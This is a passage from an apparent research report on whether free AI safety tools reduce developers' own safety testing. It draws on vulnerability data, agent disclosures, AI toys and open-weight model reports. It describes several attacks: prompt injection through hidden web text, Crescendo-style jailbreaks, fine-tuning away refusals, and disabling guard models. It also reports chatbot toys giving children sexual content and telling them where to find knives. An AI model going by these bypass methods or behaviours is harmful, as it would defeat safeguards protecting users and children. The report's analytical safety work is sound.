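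These percentages apply to small numbers. Before the launch, researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on recipients' code averaged 0.078 credited flaws a month in that code and 0.020 elsewhere. Applying the percentages to those averages gives a loss of about 0.044 a month in recipients' code and a gain of about 0.029 elsewhere, so the gain would have offset roughly two thirds of the recipients' loss. Mosk's direct estimate shows these researchers' total output rising instead, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The fall in credited flaws in recipients' code may also continue a decline that began during 2025.

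Credits measure output, not effort. Someone could have spent as much time on Windows as before and found half as much because Microsoft had found the flaws first. The increase in credits elsewhere makes it more likely that people did shift their effort, but the register doesn't record how they spent their time.

Outside reports of flaws in the recipients' products roughly tripled, so the recipients didn't lose outside scrutiny overall. Most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024, but even reports with at least one finder from the 2024 group about doubled. The 57 percent therefore describes established specialists relative to other researchers. Many newcomers were presumably using publicly available AI models, though Mosk doesn't test this.

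It isn't clear whether users ended up safer. Attackers exploited a smaller share of recipients' flaws soon after disclosure, but the number they exploited didn't change, because the model had mostly found flaws that attackers weren't using. Finding those flaws first may prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell.

### Repairs that kept pace and reports that piled up

Finding flaws protects users only if someone fixes them, so Mosk checked whether the increase in discoveries slowed repairs. The check used 658 flaws reported to software makers by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Recipients fixed these about as quickly as before, relative to other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

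Both measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast these could be verified, disclosed and patched. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 recipients. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many flaws have been found but don't yet appear in any repair statistics.

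Part of such a queue is visible in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, tracking the flaws in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. At the start of November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed, and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, Garrity wrote in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

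The true number of fixes is higher than Garrity's count. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) for the same date lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, about one in eight. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Garrity counted entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every flaw patched since it was reported, whether or not the maintainer replied. Many reports were also recent, as the total was only 1,596 in late May (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). But that doesn't fully explain why so few flaws were patched, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious reports had passed their 90-day deadline without publication.

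The ledger doesn't contradict Mosk's repair times, because the two mostly cover different groups. KIberblick points out that the ledger excludes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products. Mosk measured companies with paid security staff, while the ledger mostly measures projects that may have a handful of volunteers. Both groups got longer lists of flaws when the same model searched their code, but only the companies worked through theirs.

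For the second group, a free tool can even take time away from other security work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered maintainers free scans when the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects could ask for the unreviewed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, all of which somebody had to read. Of the 34 for which VulnCheck gives results, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited assessment. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since late October, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

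From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days before publishing others, down from 90 days for both, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. It accepts that the shorter waits may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a patch with each report where possible and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

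### From finding flaws to filtering messages

Mythos is much closer to garak or PyRIT than to a guard model. With it, a company's own search for flaws takes less work, and the company then has to repair every real flaw it finds, whereas a guard model blocks a message and creates no further work. Glasswing is therefore decent evidence that a good testing tool can raise the output of a company's own testing, but hardly any evidence about Llama Guard.

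Glasswing bears on the worry that careful developers will stop their own work once they have a free tool. Its recipients are among the most careful software companies, and they published eight times as many of their own findings. But they had set up their security work long before. They employed people who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and their customers include governments and banks that would notice a breach. The ten people behind the tenants' chatbot have none of this. If a free kit gave them 45 possible failures to check, their experience would probably be closer to Stenberg's than to Microsoft's.

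The movement of outside researchers from one product to another carries over even less well to AI. It depended on many companies paying for reports, so that researchers displaced from one product could earn money on another. Few smaller AI developers are likely to pay outsiders to attack their chatbots, so there may be no outside researchers to displace and no other paid work for them to move to.

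It also depended on unequal access, because the companies had Mythos and the outsiders didn't. That gap has been narrowing, first with the June expansion and then in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). With an open-weight guard model, there was never a gap. Outside testers can download the guard that protects the tenants' chatbot, and so can an attacker, who can then practise in private until a message gets through.

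## What do companies building on others' models disclose?

A comparison of how AI companies test their own products has to start from what they choose to publish, because no public register lists those tests. Software flaws do have such a register, which is how researchers could count the ones in Microsoft's and Cisco's products.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered this information for 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or updating a sales database, with little supervision. They searched what was public at the end of 2025 for 45 pieces of information about each agent, from its release date to its safety tests. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 percent responded, and only four of the 30 had substantive comments.

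Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field, such as law. They included an agent only if it attracted a lot of public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of prominent AI companies, so these are not small companies' products. But most of the developers, like the company behind the tenants' chatbot, build on another company's model (here GPT, Claude or Gemini), and that company has already done some safety work on it.

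### Thirty agents and 135 blanks

Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, nothing about testing by outsiders for 23, and no description of any guardrails for nine. Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concerned safety, and 135 of those 240 entries were blank.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Fields with no public information |
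|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |

Enterprise agents did worst. Most of them come from builder platforms, such as Zapier and Salesforce, where a business assembles an agent for its own staff or customers. These platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. The business has to decide which modules to switch on and whether to test the agent.

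None of the companies that built on someone else's model had published a system card for its agent. A system card is a document in which the developer reports its safety tests. Only four agents had one of their own: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, as do the three products with documented outside testing.

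Crowding out would produce this pattern, because a company whose supplier has tested the model may see less need to test the agent. A difference in resources would also produce it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have large safety teams and many people watching them. Microsoft relies heavily on OpenAI's models for its agents, yet Staufer and colleagues place it among the most thorough reporters on safety. That suggests a company's size and prominence explain a good part of the gap.

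The researchers recorded only information about the agent itself, not about the model underneath. A company whose agent runs on Claude would get a blank even if it cited Anthropic's tests of Claude. The rule is reasonable because much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions. An agent that can delete customer records may do so by mistake even if its model refuses to discuss weapons. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who see only documents about the model may be falsely reassured. But under this rule, a company that relied on its supplier's tests gets the same blank as one that tested its agent privately.

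Readers may learn little about a company's safety work from a missing disclosure. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent that reads it. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and outside researchers discovered several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025. Perplexity had clearly done some safety work, but it is unknown how much of it went into testing Comet.

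The developers did disclose other safeguards. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and 18 had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting security flaws. Corporate buyers routinely ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, but few ask how an agent responds to a web page designed to hijack it. If companies mostly publish what buyers ask for, these records reflect buyers' demands more than the amount of testing companies do.

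### A free tool and an outside test at HubSpot

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is the clearest case in the index of a company using another company's free safety tool. Its Breeze platform lets businesses create agents from templates without writing code, and includes a ready-made agent that researches and contacts potential customers. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, and according to Staufer and colleagues it uses Purple Llama "as a model protection layer". Purple Llama is Meta's collection of free tools, which includes Llama Guard and CyberSecEval. HubSpot also hired the security firm PacketLabs to carry out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the test.

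The public record is consistent with at least three different effects of Purple Llama on HubSpot's own safety work. Suppose HubSpot spent 200 hours on the penetration test and its other checks on Breeze. Without Purple Llama, it might have built its own filter and spent 600 hours testing it, in which case the free tool displaced 400 hours of work. Or it might have trusted OpenAI's built-in safeguards and spent 50 hours, in which case the free tool added 150 hours, perhaps because installing it made engineers ask what else could get through. Or HubSpot's customers might have insisted on a penetration test whatever filter it used, in which case the free tool made no difference.

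HubSpot paid for a test as well as using the tool, so the tool did not completely displace its own safety work. But HubSpot is a large company whose customers can demand such tests, so its case is weak evidence about a company of ten people.

Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* gives the product's defences 8 points out of 15, partly because of Purple Llama, and reports that PacketLabs found prompt injection "was not fully remediated". Adversa AI sells AI security services, so this needs independent confirmation. If it's right, the outside test did a different job from the free tool by exposing a weakness the tool had left open.

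Any displacement may happen one step further down, among HubSpot's customers. On its trust centre, HubSpot lists controls for each Breeze feature, such as a promise that model suppliers won't train on customer data, and matches them to items in well-known risk frameworks. Elsewhere, it tells customers that its systems are "independently audited". If a letting agency has just written instructions for a Breeze agent that writes to tenants, nobody has tested that agent yet, but the agency could easily conclude from HubSpot's statements that somebody has. Breeze asks for a person's approval before an agent acts, unless the customer turns that off, and agents that start automatically can run without it. According to Staufer and colleagues, the customer is responsible for the particular agent's guardrails. The agency is the smaller developer here, and it's too small for the index to cover.

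### Toys that run on a supplier's model

Makers of AI toys are closer to that size, and consumer groups have tested their products two years in a row. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys that hold conversations with children. One couldn't stay online long enough to be tested. The other three ran on commercially available language models, but the researchers could identify the exact model only for Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

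The National (2025) reported that FoloToy's Kumma explained how to light a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, discussed sexual subjects in depth. FoloToy could have had two kinds of help from OpenAI in preventing this. GPT-4o was trained to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content. The researchers couldn't tell whether toy makers had to use those tools, or whether any did. FoloToy seems to have either trusted the tools too much or not used them, and these problems call for different remedies.

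OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear and reviewed it. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes tighter rules on age-appropriate content and topics, which the company now enforces through its own control layer in the cloud. FoloToy says it wants its own rules, rather than the behaviour of any one model, to govern child safety. PIRG tested the bear again and found it "better behaved". A year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

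FoloToy almost certainly did more safety work of its own after it lost its supplier and appeared in news reports around the world as the maker of a teddy bear that talked about sex. As far as anyone can tell, a free tool had nothing to do with the increase. The company's account also begins with PIRG's findings, so it doesn't show how much testing FoloToy had done before then, or whether it had done less because of OpenAI's safeguards.

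The Kumma bear may behave better because of FoloToy's rules, a different model, or both. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Kumma was back on sale with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that by the time PIRG published another report, FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that the company was still banned.

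Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, faced similar publicity with a worse result. PIRG found that its plastic bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". When PIRG tested the bunny again for its 2026 report, it still gave explicit answers and also said where to find knives and bleach. The bunny's filters, like those of a $120 toy panda in the same tests, became less reliable as conversations went on. The American television station WSB-TV also tried the bunny, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, according to its box. The toy first refused to say where the matches were, but on another occasion suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove.

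FoloToy and Alilo each announced a review, and only later tests by outsiders showed which review had worked. So a company's statement that it has checked its product is weak evidence of how much it checked.

Miko, an Indian company that makes small talking robots, comes closest to saying openly that it relies on a supplier for safety. In Google Cloud's *Miko.ai*, a marketing story about a customer, Miko's chief executive calls Google's Gemini model "key" to safe and reliable interactions with children. Miko uses Gemini to catch made-up facts in its robots' answers, and its chief technology officer says that including AI in quality checks has led to "faster release cycles". That could mean that Miko now checks far more answers than people could, that each new version gets less scrutiny before it reaches children, or that Miko spends the time it saves on riskier features. The story gives no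 figures for tests or staff hours. Google Cloud charges for its services, so this is evidence about relying on a supplier, and only indirectly about free tools.

It's unclear whose model the Miko Mini robot uses. Miko's engineers told WSB-TV that the company had designed the model from scratch, but Murray and colleagues found "GPT" listed for the robot on Miko's website. Both may have been true at different times.

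The AI companies that supply toy makers say that safety is the toy makers' job. OpenAI's policies require companies that use its models to keep minors safe, although OpenAI says it also runs classifiers on its services to detect harm to minors. PIRG's researchers tried to sign up as developers with several AI companies, and Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes each time. General-purpose models have lowered the cost of launching a toy far more than free kits have lowered the cost of testing one, so more companies will be able to skip the testing, whether or not free tools give them a reason to.

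In an open letter asking AI toy makers for more information, the child safety group Fairplay (2026) and its co-signers complained that companies don't make clear which models they use, how they test their products or what guardrails they have. PIRG's R.J. Cross, quoted in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, said that many of the problems "could have been easily spotted" if companies had looked harder. If that's right, some of these companies did very little testing of their own, but that doesn't show they would have done more without a supplier's safeguards to rely on.

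### Why published records can't settle the question

Companies can disclose more or less without changing their testing. A company that installs a free evaluation suite gets a score it can publish immediately, so it may look more diligent than a competitor whose engineers spend weeks testing a model with difficult questions but keep no record. A lawyer may also advise a company not to publish bad test results.

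A before-and-after comparison would also need records from before the tools existed, and there are hardly any. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and the first edition of the AI Agent Index covered 2024. The second edition doesn't extend that series, because Staufer and colleagues substantially changed both the rules for including agents and the information they collected. (Developers of open-weight models often publish a report with each new version, which at least gives a series to compare.)

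Careful companies may be more likely to install a free safety tool, so comparing companies that use one with companies that don't could be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careful and would each spend 100 hours testing a product, while the other 80 would each spend 10. Suppose also that installing a guard model leads any developer to cut its testing by a fifth.

| | Developers | Number that install the guard | Hours of testing without it | Hours of testing with it |
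|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 16 | 100 | 80 |
| Others | 80 | 24 | 10 | 8 |

The 40 developers with the guard average 36.8 hours of testing, compared with 16 hours for the 60 without it. A survey would find that guard users test more than twice as much as the others, even though the guard reduced testing at every company that installed it.

Events outside a company can also make a free tool appear to increase the company's own safety work. After a scandal, a toy maker may install a guard model and hire testers in the same month, and the guard model will then appear to have led to the hiring. Pressure can affect a whole industry at once. In late November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts called on Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon was removing many of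 them and introducing tough new safety checks. If toy makers test more in 2027, Amazon's actions will probably explain much of the increase, whatever free tools come out that year.

Surveys of companies could fill some of these gaps, but they often cover adoption. In a McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62 percent of respondents said in mid-2025 that their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A survey on displacement would need to cover which safety tools a company uses, when it installed them, and how many hours it spent testing its own product before and after. It would also need to report results by company size, because an average dominated by firms like HubSpot would hide what happens at a company of ten people. No survey seems to have done all of this.

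### Studies that could measure the effect

If a free tool reached some developers earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups, as Mosk did with Glasswing's recipients and Chinese firms. All developers can get open-weight guard models, but a model may work well in some languages before others. Suppose a guard model starts to work well in German in March but not in Polish until September. Between February and August, developers of German chatbots go from 30 hours of testing per product to 26, while developers of Polish chatbots go from 28 to 29. The guard's estimated effect is the German change minus the Polish change, a fall of 5 hours. This estimate is right only if German developers would otherwise have followed the Polish trend, which a researcher could check by comparing the two groups in earlier months.

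Withdrawing a free tool would test the same idea in reverse, and Google is about to withdraw one. Its Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity, supplied the labels for RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset behind most of the guard model comparison by Harsh and colleagues. Google has said that it will end the service after 2026. If Perspective's users then start building and testing their own filters, that would suggest the service had been displacing such work.

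If companies don't resume their own safety work after Google closes Perspective, the result will be harder to interpret. Perspective could have displaced that work even so, because a company that let its expertise lapse while relying on the tool may be unable to start again. Many users will switch to a free guard model instead. Some will have adjusted as soon as Google announced the closure, so it is too late to get an ideal baseline. Many also use Perspective to moderate comments that people write, not to screen an AI product. It would still be worth asking users how they test their filters in the few weeks before the service closes.

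A randomised trial would address the problem that careful companies choose tools more often. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of developers free help installing a public guard model, since they couldn't withhold the model itself. Suppose 60 percent of developers with the offer install the guard, compared with 20 percent of the rest, and six months later those with the offer average 27 hours of testing and the rest average 30. The offer reduced testing by an average of 3 hours. Only 40 percent of the developers who received it installed the guard because of it, so the average reduction among them is 3 divided by 0.4, or 7.5 hours.

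This calculation assumes that the offer changes testing only by getting the guard installed. If an engineer who comes to help also explains what to test, the trial will repeat the problem with Balayn and colleagues' fairness tutorial. The trial would also have to be large. If testing hours vary between developers with a standard deviation of 40, a researcher needs about 2,800 developers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-hour difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If everybody with the offer installed the guard and nobody else did, about 450 in each group would be enough. Nearly all the extra developers are needed because the offer doesn't change whether some developers install the guard.

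The trial should also count the product-specific failures that each team found and fixed, because cheaper tests can reduce the hours a team spends without reducing what it finds. Outside testers could then put the same unpublished questions to every product, much as PIRG did with the toys. This would measure total protection without relying on the companies' own statements. The testers would need to hold long conversations as well as ask single questions, since the toys' filters often failed only after several minutes.

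Budgets and staffing records could supply the rest at larger companies. A builder platform is especially well placed to help, because it can see when a customer switches on an optional guardrail module and might also see how many tests the customer runs in the weeks before and after. But platforms have little reason to publish a finding that their guardrails make customers careless, and might agree to publish one only if an outside researcher did the analysis. A company of ten probably has no such records. One engineer may do the testing between other jobs, and a researcher would have to ask that engineer to keep a diary.

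## What do developers of open-weight models report?

Developers of open-weight models leave a better record than toy makers because they publish technical reports. A guard model is also an especially poor substitute for these developers' other safety work. If the tenants' company runs an open-weight model on its own server and screens every message with Llama Guard, a fraudster who wants to send tenants fake eviction notices can still download the same model and run it without Llama Guard.

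In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that filters can be very valuable to release with an open-weight model, but that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. Models are also sometimes run without a filter. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), Agarwal tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI both on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter switched on, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights with no such filter.

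In the one-developer model, a guard's protection g is therefore zero against the fraudster. A developer that wants 10 units of protection against fraudsters has to build all 10 into the AI model itself, however many guards exist. If it does less because a guard is available, that is harmful displacement. The guard is still useful to the tenants' company, whose customers can't switch it off.

Safety work on the model itself is hard to make permanent, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples, to stop it refusing requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. In outside tests, the best defences have held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars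 to remove. The developer also can't recall a faulty model. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it can't withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite a filter for material on biological threats that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered model knew much less about biological threats, though it could still answer questions about them when given a textbook. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering wouldn't stop the fraudster, because a model that can write a formal letter can also write a fake eviction notice.

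### Ten popular model families

Casper and colleagues also checked which safeguards developers report using. From the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model. They looked for five safeguards: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing what happens when someone tampers with it, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable.

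Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. IBM gave it a section, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft a paragraph each, and Alibaba and Google one to three sentences each. DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and an academic group called GSAI-ML didn't mention it. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on what gpt-oss could do after hostile fine-tuning. No developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards. Some of the passages on data also concern safety training late in the process, which doesn't prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge.

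The researchers also looked at six families of image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. The developers of only two, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, mentioned choosing data for safety, again in one to three sentences, and no developer mentioned the other safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People who make such images run the models themselves, so a guard released with a model would not stop them.

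Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and say they didn't judge the quality of what developers described. They suggest the gaps may exist because developers aren't using these methods, are using them without saying so, or are waiting for methods that work.

A developer can have a blank in all five categories and still have tested its model's safety, as DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) summarises a safety report on the same model. The tests covered several languages and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and DeepSeek used both open-source benchmarks and its own. Casper and colleagues left such tests out because they aren't specific to open-weight models.

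All six developers that mentioned choosing data for safety also give away a safety tool. Five publish guard models, and Microsoft publishes PyRIT. Making a free tool evidently doesn't stop a company from working on its models, but this pattern may only show that rich companies do more of everything. Alibaba fits displacement best, since it built the guard model Qwen3Guard but wrote at most three sentences about safe data for Qwen3. But IBM published both a guard model and the longest account of its data. All six companies also made their own tools, whereas displacement is mainly a worry about companies that use tools made by others.

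The review also provides little evidence about smaller developers. Seven of the ten organisations are large companies or frontier laboratories, and of the other three, only GSAI-ML is likely to have been short of money or staff. Moonshot, Mistral and Meta aren't among the ten.

### Kimi K2 and a borrowed kit

Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the company used Promptfoo, a free kit, for its own safety tests. Moonshot chose it to write hostile prompts and analyse the replies at scale. It ran the same tests on two DeepSeek models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

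Each Promptfoo plugin covers one type of harm, and its strategies are ways of disguising a request or building up to it. Moonshot used 47 plugins, ranging from self-harm to malicious code, and reported results for five strategies. One, called Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one. For each combination of plugin and strategy, Moonshot generated three prompts in English and, where the plugin allowed it, three in Chinese, or between about 700 and 1,400 prompts for each model. People then reviewed the results in several rounds.

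In the crime category, Kimi K2 passed every test with an undisguised request. It passed only 58 percent when an automated attacker kept revising the request, and 56 percent under the Crescendo attack. Under the automated attacker, Qwen passed 53 percent and DeepSeek-V3 only 21 percent. The category has 11 plugins, so each percentage is based on at most 66 prompts, and the gap between Kimi K2 and Qwen is about three prompts.

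Promptfoo probably enabled a broader test than Moonshot would have written from scratch, though Moonshot's staff still had to check which plugins worked in Chinese and review the replies. Moonshot surely had the resources to write its own tests, since its report names more than 150 contributors and describes training a model with a trillion parameters. Without Promptfoo, it might have written fewer prompts but made them better suited to the model.

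The choice of tests suggests that the kit influenced what Moonshot looked for. One plugin checks for "Competitor Endorsement", which matters to a company whose chatbot might recommend a rival, but hardly matters for a general-purpose model that no business has deployed yet. *Kimi K2* notes that some plugins concern the misuse of outside tools and may have limited relevance to a model tested without them. But the same report promotes Kimi K2 mainly for its skill as an agent, and agents routinely use such tools. Testing the model's behavior with those tools would have been more relevant.

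The safety section doesn't describe any test of tampering either. Moonshot also released the base version of Kimi K2, from before the training that turns a model into an assistant, so a user who wants fewer refusals may not need to tamper with the model. Promptfoo's plugin for chemical and biological weapons would have supplied at most 30 prompts, and these test whether the model refuses. They don't show how much a version without refusals could help someone build a weapon.

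Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did give a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, some tools when they tested it. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their makers' external safeguards turned off for the test.

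Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no active defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI describe their results as preliminary. Kimi K3 is also a much newer model, so its results can't confirm or contradict Kimi K2's scores. The results do show that giving a model a network to attack can reveal things that a thousand chat prompts would not.

### K2-Horizon's 88 tasks

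K2-Horizon, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, is a family of six open-weight models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes much more safety testing than *Kimi K2* does. MBZUAI tested each model on 16,458 prompts from 88 tasks, which came from 65 existing datasets, and used another company's language model to grade the replies. It also tested an older model of its own and two models from other developers, bringing the total to about 148,000 graded replies.

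The software behind these tests, libra-eval, is free, but MBZUAI had a part in developing it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Libra-Leaderboard*, and many of them worked at MBZUAI or at LibrAI, a company with close ties to the university. Three of them, including the first author, Haonan Li, are also core contributors to K2-Horizon. However, Li and colleagues had created only ten of the 57 datasets in libra-eval when they published it, and borrowed the rest.

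K2-Horizon is evidence about the work needed to start running evaluations, but it can't show what happens when a developer discovers someone else's evaluation suite. Li and his colleagues had already collected the datasets, fixed inconsistent scoring and written software that runs an evaluation with a single command, so testing six models instead of one took little extra effort. Other developers can use the same software, but they still have to understand the results.

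A large number of tasks can also make a test look more demanding than it is. In the 2024 study, 26 models averaged more than 90 percent on about a third of the tasks. K2-Horizon's largest model got a perfect score on two well-known sets of harmful requests. Tasks this easy raise a model's average without revealing much about the model. *K2-Horizon* also warns that its scores are probably optimistic because nobody adapted the prompts to the model's replies.

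MBZUAI added four sets of questions about the United Arab Emirates, including harmful requests that involve its government bodies, royal family and infrastructure. K2-Horizon refused 199 of the 200 harmful requests, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 192. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the other two models missed some harmful requests because they lacked regional context. The difference is small, but a general suite leaves out this sort of testing. In this case, MBZUAI added the local tests even though it also ran 88 general tasks.

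### When the model can act

MBZUAI also tested its largest model as an agent on 311 tasks adapted from five outside benchmarks, of which 254 were malicious and 57 harmless. Some malicious tasks were direct requests, while others hid harmful instructions in web pages or files that the agent would read. Adapting the benchmarks took work, including setting up an isolated environment for each run and having people review the longer conversations. Three models from other developers did the same tasks.

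The table shows how often each model gave no usable help with a malicious task, and how often it completed a harmless one.

| Model | Direct requests (194) | Hidden instructions (40) | All malicious tasks (254) | Harmless tasks completed (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 77.3% | 55.0% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 74.7% | 40.0% | 65.4% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.5% | 40.0% | 58.7% | 86.0% |
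| K2-Horizon (MBZUAI) | 66.0% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon scored 97.6 percent on refusing general harmful requests in chat, but fully refused only 58 percent of direct malicious requests as an agent. It did worst on requests that called for a harmful action, such as running malicious code, without using obviously threatening words. A developer that ran only the chat tests would have had a much more favourable picture. MBZUAI's own model came last overall, so the university probably didn't design the comparison to favour it. However, each model attempted each task only once, and a single task accounts for 2.5 points of the score on hidden instructions.

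Here the borrowed benchmarks seem to have enabled safety testing. MBZUAI might have tested its agent without them, but designing 311 tasks from scratch would have taken much longer. It is less clear whether the testing made the models safer. MBZUAI released them with the weaknesses it had found, and recommended that people approve an agent's important actions and limit its access to files and code. Even for chat, it recommended external safeguards and testing for each application.

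GLM-5.2's first place is another reason not to conclude much from what developers leave out of their documentation. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any of their five safeguards in Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the same series. Z.ai may have started doing more safety work between the two versions, or it may have done some all along without describing it. GLM-5.2's score also involved a tradeoff, as it completed fewer harmless tasks than the others.

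These comparisons are a benefit of free tools. Moonshot used Promptfoo to test DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and MBZUAI tested models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. So even if a developer does no testing, a competitor may test that developer's model and publish the results. This adds to the total amount of testing even if the developer's own safety work doesn't change, although the competitor might choose tests that suit its own model.

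### DeepSeek's filter and its model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rates its model alone as moderately safe, at about the level of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rates the model with a "risk control system" added as superior. DeepSeek also acknowledges that fine-tuning could weaken a public model's protections.

DeepSeek's risk control system can protect people who use its own service. A company that downloads R1 gets only the moderately safe model unless it installs its own protection, and a fraudster won't install any. If DeepSeek was mainly concerned with its own service, the filter would have given it less reason to make the model safer, and everyone who downloaded the weights would be worse off. There's no evidence that DeepSeek reasoned this way. The filter also seems to be DeepSeek's own, so this would not be displacement by a free tool, but a free guard model could have the same effect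 on a developer that runs a service and releases its weights.

### Means without a motive

Most of these developers could afford to do more. MBZUAI can train a 375-billion-parameter model and build an isolated environment for an agent, so it could certainly fine-tune its own model on harmful examples and test the result. But in its chat tests, MBZUAI assumes an ordinary user typing into a chat window. Casper and colleagues mention two recent toolkits for testing how models respond to tampering. The toolkits don't cover every kind of attack, and no standard procedure exists yet, but cost can't be what stops a developer of this size from running such tests.

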